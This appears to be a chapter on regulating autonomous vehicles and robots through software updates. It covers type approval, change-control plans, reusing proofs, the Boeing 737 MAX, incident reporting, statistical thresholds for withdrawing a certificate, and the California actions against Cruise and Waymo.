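A driverless taxi approved in one member state could still need national or local permission to carry passengers in another. The Commission's 2022 rules, which it amended in March 2026, covered driverless passenger and goods vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, but left member states free to regulate how such vehicles circulate and how local transport services use them safely.

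### UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates

Few manufacturers could apply to an authority for every software update, so UN Regulation No. 156 has the authority first audit the company's software update management system and issue a certificate of compliance. SecureWorld, a security trade publication, reports that the certificate lasts at most three years and that the authority may check at any time whether the company still complies. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes this audit-based approach in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as very different from conventional vehicle regulation.

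*UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021) then requires the manufacturer to consider, for each update, whether entries in the approval documents need to change, whether the existing test results no longer cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its type approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go to the authority before installing it. Zastrow's (2021) slides for the carmaker Stellantis give the example of new steering software, which needs an extension of the steering approval and a new software identification number. An inspector can later read that number from the car and compare it with the approval.

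The manufacturer also records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether any of those systems have type approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. An auditor who suspects that a manufacturer has classified a risky update as harmless can therefore look up the manufacturer's reasons.

This process is weak because the company answers the three questions itself, and the authority may never see an update that the company judges irrelevant. An engineer can often trace which tests are affected by a changed line of steering software. When a person detector is retrained, however, the correct answer to the second question is usually that every test involving people is out of date. A company that updates its detector every two weeks has a strong incentive to conclude that fewer tests are affected.

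An update that suits cars already on the road may not suit new ones, which may contain newer hardware or have to meet newer rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) summarises a plan to add software identification and update provisions to thirteen UN regulations. Manufacturers could then hold separate approvals for the software of registered cars and new ones, and avoid repeating tests where possible. A UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and will return to it at a later session.

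### Substantial modification of a machine

The EU Machinery Regulation has a narrower test, which also covers changes made by the owner. A physical or digital modification made after sale is substantial if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. Further protection here means either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

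Suppose a factory replaces its robot arm's gripper with a circular saw. The modification is substantial if the arm's manufacturer never planned for saws and the saw needs a guard that stops the arm when someone opens the guard. The factory then counts as the manufacturer and must carry out a new conformity assessment. In a linked production line, these duties extend only to the machines whose safety the change affects.

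This test works well for saws, but less well for a person detector that becomes slightly worse at recognising crouching workers after an update. The risk has increased, but a new guard may not be needed, or the obvious remedy may be to restore the old software. If the manufacturer planned regular updates from the start, they fall outside the definition altogether. The manufacturer remains responsible for keeping the machine safe, but the law does not clearly require anyone to repeat the assessment.

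### Changes agreed in advance

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified, meaning that the provider did not plan the change in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Vehicles under EU type approval fall largely outside these rules, but agreeing changes beforehand could work for them too.

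The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has more experience with approving changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the criteria for passing. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A significant change needs a new application unless it follows the plan.

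The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The program shows the user how to move the probe and checks whether the image is good enough. In the main study, eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists could assess the size of the left ventricle in 98.8% of the scans. The plan allowed the company to improve its algorithms later, provided the new version passed the agreed tests.

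Caption Guidance suits this arrangement because its task stays the same and experts can grade its images. A plan for the Model D could likewise allow its maker to retrain the person detector, as long as the new version misses no more than 3 of 3,000 test encounters. But the maker could train several candidates and release whichever passes. A detector that really misses 0.15% of people, when the target is 0.1%, has a 34% chance of passing this test. If the maker tries five such detectors and their results are independent, at least one has an 88% chance of passing. An authority should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep the test data away from the developers.

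The plan also fixes the tests before anyone knows what the robot will meet. If the 3,000 encounters include no mirrored shopfronts, a new version can handle mirrored shopfronts worse than the old one and still pass every test.

### How much confidence carries over

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that version 4.2 of the Model D's software meets its safety target, and 90% confident that version 4.3 is at least as safe. If both beliefs are true, version 4.3 also meets the target. The chance that at least one is false is at most 15% (5% + 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in version 4.3 before it has run.

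That minimum falls with every update whose evidence rests only on comparison with the previous version:

| Updates since the tested version | Guaranteed minimum | If the judgements are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 65% | 69% |
| 5 | 45% | 56% |
| 9 | 5% | 37% |

The real probability may be much higher, because a version slightly worse than the last can still meet the target, but the assessor would need other evidence to claim that it is. A maker can keep the minimum from falling below 85% by comparing every new version directly with version 4.2, if each comparison justifies 90% confidence.

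A clean record with the new version does not necessarily raise the 85%. In the worst case consistent with the two beliefs, the failure rate is either exactly at the target or just above it, and no amount of driving can distinguish the two. Driving can raise the figure only if the assessor also has prior confidence in a stricter goal, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the 95% and 90% concern the goal in the example from Zhao and colleagues, a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor would have needed no test miles to be 95% confident that the old version was at least as safe as human drivers. To have the same confidence in the new version, the assessor would need 112 million miles without a death, by the same formula. Waymo's whole fleet would take about seven months to drive that far at its recent pace, and a company that updates its software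 more often than that would never complete the distance with one version.

An assessor who starts from their beliefs about the old version's failure rate can be too optimistic about the new version, even when they are certain that it is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. An assessor might take this shortcut because they reason that it must be cautious if the new version is better.

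For example, suppose the assessor thinks the old version is equally likely to fail on average once in 1,000 hours (a bad version) or once in 100,000 (a good one). The new version then runs for 3,000 hours without failing. If the assessor applies the old beliefs to the new version, a bad version would have had only a 5% chance of surviving that long, and the expected failure rate drops to one in 17,000 hours. But suppose the update would have halved the failure rate of a bad version, to one in 2,000 hours, and left a good one unchanged. A bad version would then have had a 22% chance of surviving the test, so survival is weaker evidence that the version is good. The correct expected rate is one in 9,800 hours, which is higher than the first estimate even though the update would have made a bad version safer.

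The 90% confidence that the new version is no worse needs its own evidence, which the maker can gather by replaying recorded encounters through both versions. If the new version does at least as well as the old one in all of 1,000 encounters, the zero-failure bound still allows it to be worse in up to 0.3% of encounters. The new version can also be safer on average but more dangerous for some people. If the old version missed 10 children and 40 adults in a large test, and the new one misses 20 children and 10 adults, total misses have fallen by 40% but misses of children have doubled. An assessor should therefore check that the new version is no worse for each group and setting that matters.

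### Reusing proofs about neural networks

Retraining also invalidates a mathematical proof about a neural network, because the proof depended on the old weights. Much of the time spent producing such a proof goes into finding useful ways to split the range of inputs.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that saves how the first proof split the problem into regions and reuses those splits on the changed network. It discards splits that helped little and adds new ones where necessary. The tool still checks every region with the new weights, so the result is as reliable as a fresh proof. On average, it was 2.4 times faster than a fresh proof for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

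These gains occur mainly when the changes are small, such as rounding the weights so that the network runs faster. After extensive retraining, the old splits may be no better than guesses. Even at 2.4 times the speed, a proof that originally took 1,043 hours, as the one for the simulated braking system did, would take about 430 hours for each update.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Cheng and Yan avoid repeating some parts of the proof. Suppose the original proof showed that the first half of a network always outputs a number between 0 and 4, and that the second half is safe for any number in that range. If retraining changes only the first half, and its outputs lie between 0.2 and 3.8, the proof for the second half still holds. If the outputs can reach 4.1, engineers have to extend that proof. The same reasoning applies when engineers enlarge the set of permitted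 inputs after a vehicle meets something new. Cheng and Yan tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera.

Even with faster proofs, the maker has to recheck the statistical evidence for a proof's assumptions after a change. If the original proof assumed a camera error of at most 0.5 m, based on 3,000 images, the maker has to run the retrained network on those images again and check that they still represent the streets where the system operates.

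### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and it approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the same type certificate. Under the FAA's rules for changed products, the new and affected parts of an aircraft generally have to meet current requirements, while unaffected parts can meet the older ones. Airlines wanted pilots to move to the new model without expensive training. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

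The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down again. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to slow flight:

| | MCAS as first designed | MCAS as delivered |
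|---|---|---|
| **When it acted** | High-speed manoeuvres | Slow flight as well |
| **Trigger** | Steep angle to the airflow and high acceleration | Steep angle alone |
| **Largest single movement** | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The software took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. It could also act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, so a faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

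The rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. A single sensor was acceptable because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing justified this classification by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, which 737 crews had long trained for, and respond within four seconds.

That assumption came from earlier aircraft. On older 737s, a runaway stabiliser moved continuously and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column. MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, and Boeing had designed it to keep working while the pilot pulled back. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The US Department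 of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers were also unaware of the redesign, although FAA flight-test staff knew about it.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's later simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In real flight, that failure also made the control column shake and set off several contradictory warnings.

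On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157. Its crew had switched off the electric stabiliser control, as Boeing had instructed after the first accident, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel. When power returned to the stabiliser, MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of speed and thrust. Even so, a safety argument that relies on a crew has to allow for how crews actually behave.

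The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots can counter its push with the column. They have to train for it in a simulator.

Because MCAS was new, it had to meet modern rules even under an amended certificate. The mistake was to treat the pilots as an unchanged part of the system. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA's procedure concentrated on the changed parts and could leave out their interactions with the rest of the aircraft. It also found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. If Boeing had applied for an entirely new certificate, it could have made the same assumption about pilots and the accidents might still have happened,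 but assessors would have had more reason to question that assumption.

A delivery robot can inherit an assumption in the same way. If the Model D's safety case allows three seconds for a remote operator to respond, and a software update doubles the robot's speed, the robot may travel twice as far before the operator responds, even if the operator is as quick as before.

### Approving the driving system separately

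Road vehicle standards still provide little help with frequent updates. In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed relevant standards that international bodies had issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022, and found only seven that dealt with updates without requiring an authority to repeat the whole certification. Three newer proposals would make more of a certificate reusable.

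Under the British proposal of October 2026, a supplier's driving system would be approved separately from the car, so carmakers could fit it to several models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal suggests shared requirements for the companies' safety management systems, with validation in each vehicle.

To be reused on another vehicle, a driving system's approval has to state what the system assumes about the vehicle. Suppose the supplier assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², which stops a car from 50 km/h in 17.9 m. A delivery van that brakes at 5.5 m/s² needs 21.7 m, so it would hit a child 20 m ahead. If the approval states the braking limit, the van's maker will find the problem with one measurement of the van's braking.

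However, nobody can be sure they have listed every such assumption. Low sun might reflect off the van's long white bonnet into the camera, and no car in the supplier's tests had a bonnet like that. A list of assumptions between two parts can be incomplete, just as a list of street conditions can. Separate approval is therefore most useful for evidence about how the supplier works and how its computers fail, and least useful for perception, which depends on where the carmaker mounts the sensors. Validation in each vehicle can find some of the missing assumptions, but only if it goes beyond the list with new tests.

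### Certifying the process that makes the updates

The Dutch proposal of the same month, for audited AI management systems, goes further. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one of its aims is to avoid re-approving model updates.

UN Regulation No. 156 relies on an audited process to decide which updates need approval. The Dutch proposal would use an audited process in place of that approval. This would let companies release safety fixes quickly, and an auditor who follows fifty updates through the process may learn more about the company than one who examines a single finished model.

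However, a good process can produce a bad model. If a company's validation data contain few wheelchairs, every updated model can pass through the approved process and still fail to detect people in wheelchairs. Under Regulation No. 156, an outsider at least has an opportunity to ask about that when an update affects the approval. Without re-approval, the next opportunity may come only after an accident. A sensible compromise would combine the audited process with a change plan of the FDA's kind, so that updates could go without new approval only if they stayed within stated limits and passed tests that the authority controls.

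A single process certificate would also support a very large number of approvals. GlobalAutoRegs reports that car industry associations objected to a related UN proposal in September 2026, arguing that nobody had settled the legal consequences if someone challenges a company's certificate for its cybersecurity or software update system. If an auditor found that a company had falsified its validation records for a year, the authority would have to decide what that meant for every model update released in that year and every car that received one.

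### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose replacing the single certification decision with a list of permitted uses and contexts that the authority revises as evidence arrives. A drone might start with permission to carry parcels over suburbs, and the authority could later extend that permission to city centres or withdraw it.

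One proposal divides testing into three stages. In early-phase testing, developers check the system's parts in a laboratory and build a model of how it will behave. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world under close control and deliberately look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system works within its permitted uses and contexts while people monitor it closely at first and less so as they learn how it behaves. Developers may return the system to an earlier stage after a bad result. The proposal is modeled on the FDA's procedure for drugs, which first allows limited use under careful supervision.

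Their main example is a drone that must land at once if it loses its radio link, and might then land on a delivery robot. Tall concrete buildings make losing the link more likely in a city. Suppose the drone has a 0.1% chance of losing the link over each suburban block and a 2% chance over each city block. On a flight of twenty blocks, it will make a forced landing on about 2% of suburban trips and 33% of city trips. If a robot is underneath in one forced landing out of 100, the drone will hit one on about one suburban trip in 5,000 and one city trip in 300. The authority could allow the suburban flights now and the city flights after the designer changes the drone to land on roofs.

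Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend building such a model before the drone exists, with the uncertain probabilities left as adjustable values. Designers can then see which values matter most and measure those first in early tests. This approach also gives the authority a stated reason for each permission.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it seems, because developers may revise a robot's software at every stage, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. The results from the suburbs may therefore come from an older version than the one that flies over the city. Testing a drone also exposes pedestrians to some risk without their consent, whereas patients in a drug trial agree to take part.

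The authority also has to describe each context before it can permit or forbid it, so it may leave out a condition such as overhead tram wires. Dynamic certification lets the authority correct such a mistake sooner than a permanent certificate would, but only after the drone has encountered the wires and somebody has reported it. Companies will ask for every extension the evidence supports and have little reason to ask for a restriction, so the authority needs its own information about failures and the power to shorten the list of permitted contexts.

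## Monitoring, restricting and withdrawing a certificate

An authority can shorten a certificate's list of permitted conditions only if it learns what went wrong under those conditions. If the Model D delivery robot drives into a mirrored shopfront, someone has to tell the city, and the city may have to decide, before anyone knows the cause, whether the other robots can keep running.

### From an incident to a report

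Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States have to report the most severe crashes to NHTSA within five days and less severe ones monthly. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless services, they send the same crash reports to the state, along with several others:

| Event | What the company sends to the DMV | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
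| A police officer sees driving that could injure someone | Notice of noncompliance, marked for priority review | 24 hours after receiving it |
| A police officer sees another traffic violation | Notice of noncompliance | 72 hours after receiving it |
| Severe crash | Crash report, with later updates | 5 days |
| Less severe crash | Crash report | Monthly |
| The company identifies a safety defect | Copy of its federal defect report | The day it files with NHTSA |
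| A driverless car becomes immobilised | Summary of all such cases | Quarterly |
| Ordinary driving | Miles driven by each vehicle | Quarterly |

Notices of noncompliance began on 1 July 2026. An officer issuing one records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was driving. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers or hands it to a company representative, and the company forwards it to the DMV. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only when there was no traffic stop, so the state often relies on the company to report its own alleged violation.

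A car that drives into a road closure without hitting anyone produces no crash report. The DMV can still ask the company about it by sending a preliminary information notice, for example after a complaint or a credible online report. The company must then identify all incidents of the same type and give the software version. This matters because a video of one car cannot show whether the whole fleet has the same problem.

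Hard braking is another early sign of trouble. A company has to list the previous year's hard-braking events when it applies for a permit, but California's reporting rules for vehicles in service do not include them.

UN Regulation No. 185 also requires monitoring after approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance provides templates and defines thresholds for short-term and periodic reports, and covers confidentiality and publication. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom listed open questions about what a company should record and report after a car enters a mitigated risk condition, and whether the automated feature should then be switched off.

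### Who investigates, and what they can do

The company usually investigates first because it has the logs. NHTSA looks for defects and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot take a car off the road. In California, the DMV decides what happens to the permit.

Under UN type approval, a country that finds vehicles departing dangerously from the approved type reports this to the authority that granted the approval, which has to correct the problem. The reporting country may also ban the sale and use of those vehicles on its territory. This partly makes up for having to accept an approval it never examined.

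| Step | Who takes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Company | New software or a new procedure; the service continues |
| Recall | Company, or NHTSA by order | The company corrects every affected vehicle, often with a software update |
| Restriction | DMV | Fewer vehicles, places, road types or hours, or a person on board |
| Suspension | DMV | The permitted activity stops until the company has dealt with the problem |
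| Revocation | DMV | The permit ends, though the DMV can reverse this too |

The DMV can restrict a company's permit without waiting for a recall. If an automated driving system has an open federal recall, the DMV may also suspend the permit immediately, but only for the recalled vehicles. A company can complete a recall without losing its permit.

### Leading indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because the harm has already happened by the time they are recorded. Leading indicators are events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses. These events are much more common than crashes, so an authority could use them to detect a bad update sooner.

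In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN drafting group with a test of two leading indicators, distance headway and time to collision. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time to collision is that gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

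The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. The value is 0.5 for an indicator that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

A score of 0.883 is good, but it does not mean that 88% of warnings are correct. If the values for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 80% of crashes also flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, then for every 100,000 stretches the cut-off would flag about 20,000 harmless ones and an average of 0.8 crashes, so only about one warning in 25,000 would be followed by a crash.

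The indicator could still help an operator monitor a fleet. If an update raises the share of flagged stretches from 20% to 25%, the operator can detect the change within 10,000 stretches, because chance alone would rarely move the share by more than one percentage point. But the operator cannot tell from the Commission's figures whether crashes will also rise by a quarter, or at all. The figures show that short gaps accompany crashes, not that fleets with more short gaps later crash more often.

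The drivers in the study were also human, and an automated car might keep perfect distances and still misread a row of traffic cones. Neither indicator would reveal an object that the software fails to detect, such as a mirrored shopfront. An indicator tied to a particular claim in the safety case, such as the number of times a car enters a closed road, is better for such failures.

### A threshold for withdrawal

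Suppose a city approved the Model D on evidence that it hits a person once per 100,000 miles, and the fleet covers a million miles a quarter. The city should expect 10 collisions a quarter, but the actual count will vary even if the evidence was right. If collisions are independent, the chance of exactly *k* is

*e<sup>−10</sup> × 10<sup>k</sup> / k!*

Adding up the chances for 18 and above gives 1.4%. The city could therefore decide to withdraw the certificate if it counts 18 or more collisions in a quarter, since the certified rate would rarely produce so many. A lower threshold catches more dangerous fleets but also stops more good ones:

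| True collision rate | 15 or more | 18 or more | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.5 times as high | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Twice as high | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Three times as high | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

With a threshold of 18 collisions, a fleet that is twice as dangerous as certified still has a 30% chance of finishing the quarter below it. The city could ask the company for an explanation at 15 collisions, reduce the fleet at 18 and suspend the certificate at 22, because a needless question does much less harm than a needless suspension.

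The 1.4% applies to a single quarter. Over three years the city checks the data twelve times, and a fleet that performs exactly as certified has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold of 18 at least once. If an authority monitors ten such fleets, there is an 82% chance that at least one will reach it in that time. An authority that expects no false alarms will either punish an operator whose fleet performs as certified or stop taking its own threshold seriously.

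The city can check the collision record as often as it likes if it keeps a running score. The score starts at 1. Each collision doubles it, and every 100,000 miles of driving, the average distance between collisions at the certified rate, divides it by *e*, about 2.72. If the certified rate is correct, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The reasoning is the same as the gambler's in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. The score would reach 100 with seven collisions on the first morning, or with 22 in the first million miles. If the true rate is twice the certified one, the score takes nearly four months on average to reach 100.

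However, a long good record pushes the score far below 1. If an update doubled the collision rate after a year of driving at the certified rate, the score would take about another 13 months to reach 100. The city should therefore restart the score after each major update, even though this would cause a few more false alarms.

Unsafe rates of the most serious outcomes take the longest to detect. Waymo's robotaxis cover roughly 16 million miles a month. At that pace, 10 injury crashes would be expected in about four weeks at the robotaxis' current rate, but 10 deaths would be expected only after nearly five years at the human rate. An authority cannot wait for enough deaths to cross a threshold. It also needs mileage data to calculate these figures, and California receives that data only once a quarter.

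Some events justify action even if they happen only once. If the safety case includes the claim that the robot never moves while a person is underneath it, a single counterexample disproves that claim, whatever the collision rate.

### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. In August, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

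On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Moving out of traffic is often a sensible way to reach a mitigated risk condition, but here the decision was based on a mistaken perception of the crash. Cruise's smaller fleet had reduced how often its cars met dangerous situations, but it had no effect on this fault.

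Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the staff showed video ending when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the complete video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video at that first meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had intended the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out themselves, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some meetings. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

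On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The DMV set no end date and gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply for reinstatement.

Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ten such crashes would have taken 100 million to 1 billion miles, so counting them could not have revealed the fault in time.

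In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and the California State Assembly describes it as the only company to have lost both permits.

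California's current rules require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The dragging happened after the collision, so a company could meet that minimum without keeping a record of it. The DMV can ask for more data, but it first has to know that something happened after the collision that it should look into.

### Waymo loses the freeways

*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. Waymo then filed a recall covering the software of 3,871 vehicles. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), the recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

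On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said these encounters caused no collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The department had already imposed a restriction after the May incidents, and Waymo had taken corrective action.

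Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no authority outside California, so the pause in the other states was the company's own decision. That decision was sensible because a car with the same software would probably misread the same cones in Phoenix. Waymo continued to run on surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

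To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no timetable when the order became public. Waymo's overall safety record is of little help in this case because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

More miles would not necessarily help either, since most freeway miles contain no roadworks. The relevant number is how many work zones the corrected cars have met. If they pass 300 active zones without a mistake, the zero-failure bound means they could still enter one zone in 100, and a fleet that meets 50 zones a day could drive into one every two days. To show that this would happen no more than once a year, Waymo would need about 55,000 encounters without a mistake. It will probably have to rely on simulation and on an explanation of why the previous fix failed.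 The DMV should examine that explanation closely, because it has already approved a return once.

### Lost trust and a narrower domain

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | One crash with a serious injury, and the way the company reported it | Repeated incursions, with no reported injuries |
| **Time to the order** | 22 days | 6 days after the US 101 incursion |
| **What stopped** | All driverless service and testing in the state | Driverless service and testing on freeways |
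| **What continued** | Testing with safety drivers | Surface streets; freeway testing with specialists |
| **Condition for return** | Steps set by the DMV, with no end date | Proof of effective corrective action |
| **Elsewhere** | The company stopped all driverless cars | The company stopped all freeway rides |

Cruise's software fault was fairly narrow, and the company issued a fix within weeks. Restricting its cars to certain streets would not have resolved doubts about its account of the crash, because the DMV needs accurate reports wherever the cars drive. If officials cannot trust the account of one crash, they have less reason to trust the test results and safety case behind the permit. That loss of trust justified a full suspension, though the crash alone might not have.

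Nothing in the accounts of the Waymo order suggests that the company withheld information. The DMV could therefore leave the surface-street service running and remove the part of the operational design domain where the failures had occurred. It also acted on a leading indicator, before any car had injured a worker.

The restriction is much broader than the fault, since most stretches of freeway have no roadworks. But Waymo can keep its cars off freeways with a map, whereas a ban on entering only freeway construction zones would have depended on the cars recognising those zones, which they had failed to do.

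The restriction does not remove the weakness, and the cars still drive on city streets, which have construction zones too. Lower speeds there make a mistake less dangerous, but the DMV has reason to ask how often cars running the same software enter closed streets.

### Stopping a fleet

Once an authority makes a decision, the company has to carry it out on every robot. If the company controls the fleet, it can do this with one change to the route planner. California already requires something similar on a small scale. When an emergency official marks an area to avoid, the company must direct its cars to leave or stay out within two minutes.

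Stopping every car at once can block streets, as stationary Waymo cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Refusing new trips and sending the cars to a depot is usually better, but if the fault is in the steering or braking, each extra kilometre adds risk. A company should decide beforehand which faults call for an immediate stop, and test the stop command on a few vehicles. It also has to secure that command, because an attacker who could send it could block a city's streets.

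It may not be possible to reach privately owned vehicles when a certificate is restricted or withdrawn. Under California's rules, a manufacturer must not let the automated system in a customer's car run on public roads until the car has the available safety updates. The UN drafters are discussing a related function, which the United Kingdom calls remote termination. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would disable an automated feature until someone lifted the command. If a home robot has never been connected to the internet, someone would have to send its owner a letter instead, and some owners will ignore it.

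### Expiry, appeal and notice

A Californian deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The DMV therefore has to find a reason to act, whereas an expiry date would require the company to show periodically that its evidence still held. UN Regulation No. 156 sets an expiry date for its certificates on software update systems. However, a fleet can change completely in a few months, before a fixed date arrives, and officials may renew a familiar permit without much thought. A permit for a new type of robot in an open environment could instead expire after a year or a set number of miles, whichever came first, with a short review of new kinds of incident.

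Companies also need a way to challenge a mistaken order. In ordinary cases, the DMV gives 30 days' written notice, and a company that asks within ten days gets a hearing before the suspension takes effect. If the DMV has not decided by the effective date, it must postpone the suspension. When it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force meanwhile. This balance is reasonable because a company loses a few weeks of business if an order is mistaken, while a delayed order leaves road workers exposed to the hazard. However, the DMV's director or one of its employees conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own decision.

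People who rely on a certificate need to know when it changes. California requires the manufacturer to tell all owners of affected vehicles about a suspension, revocation or restriction, and to give the reason. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet may therefore not have to tell anyone outside the company. The Waymo order took effect on 11 November, but passengers, road crews and insurers had no official notice of it before the San Francisco Business Times made it public on 17 November.

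The same could happen with the Model D. If its certifier withdrew approval for one district, the shopkeepers who hire the robots there might learn of it only after an accident. A public register could prevent that if it listed the current software version and conditions for each certificate, and if the certifier had to update it on the day of any change.
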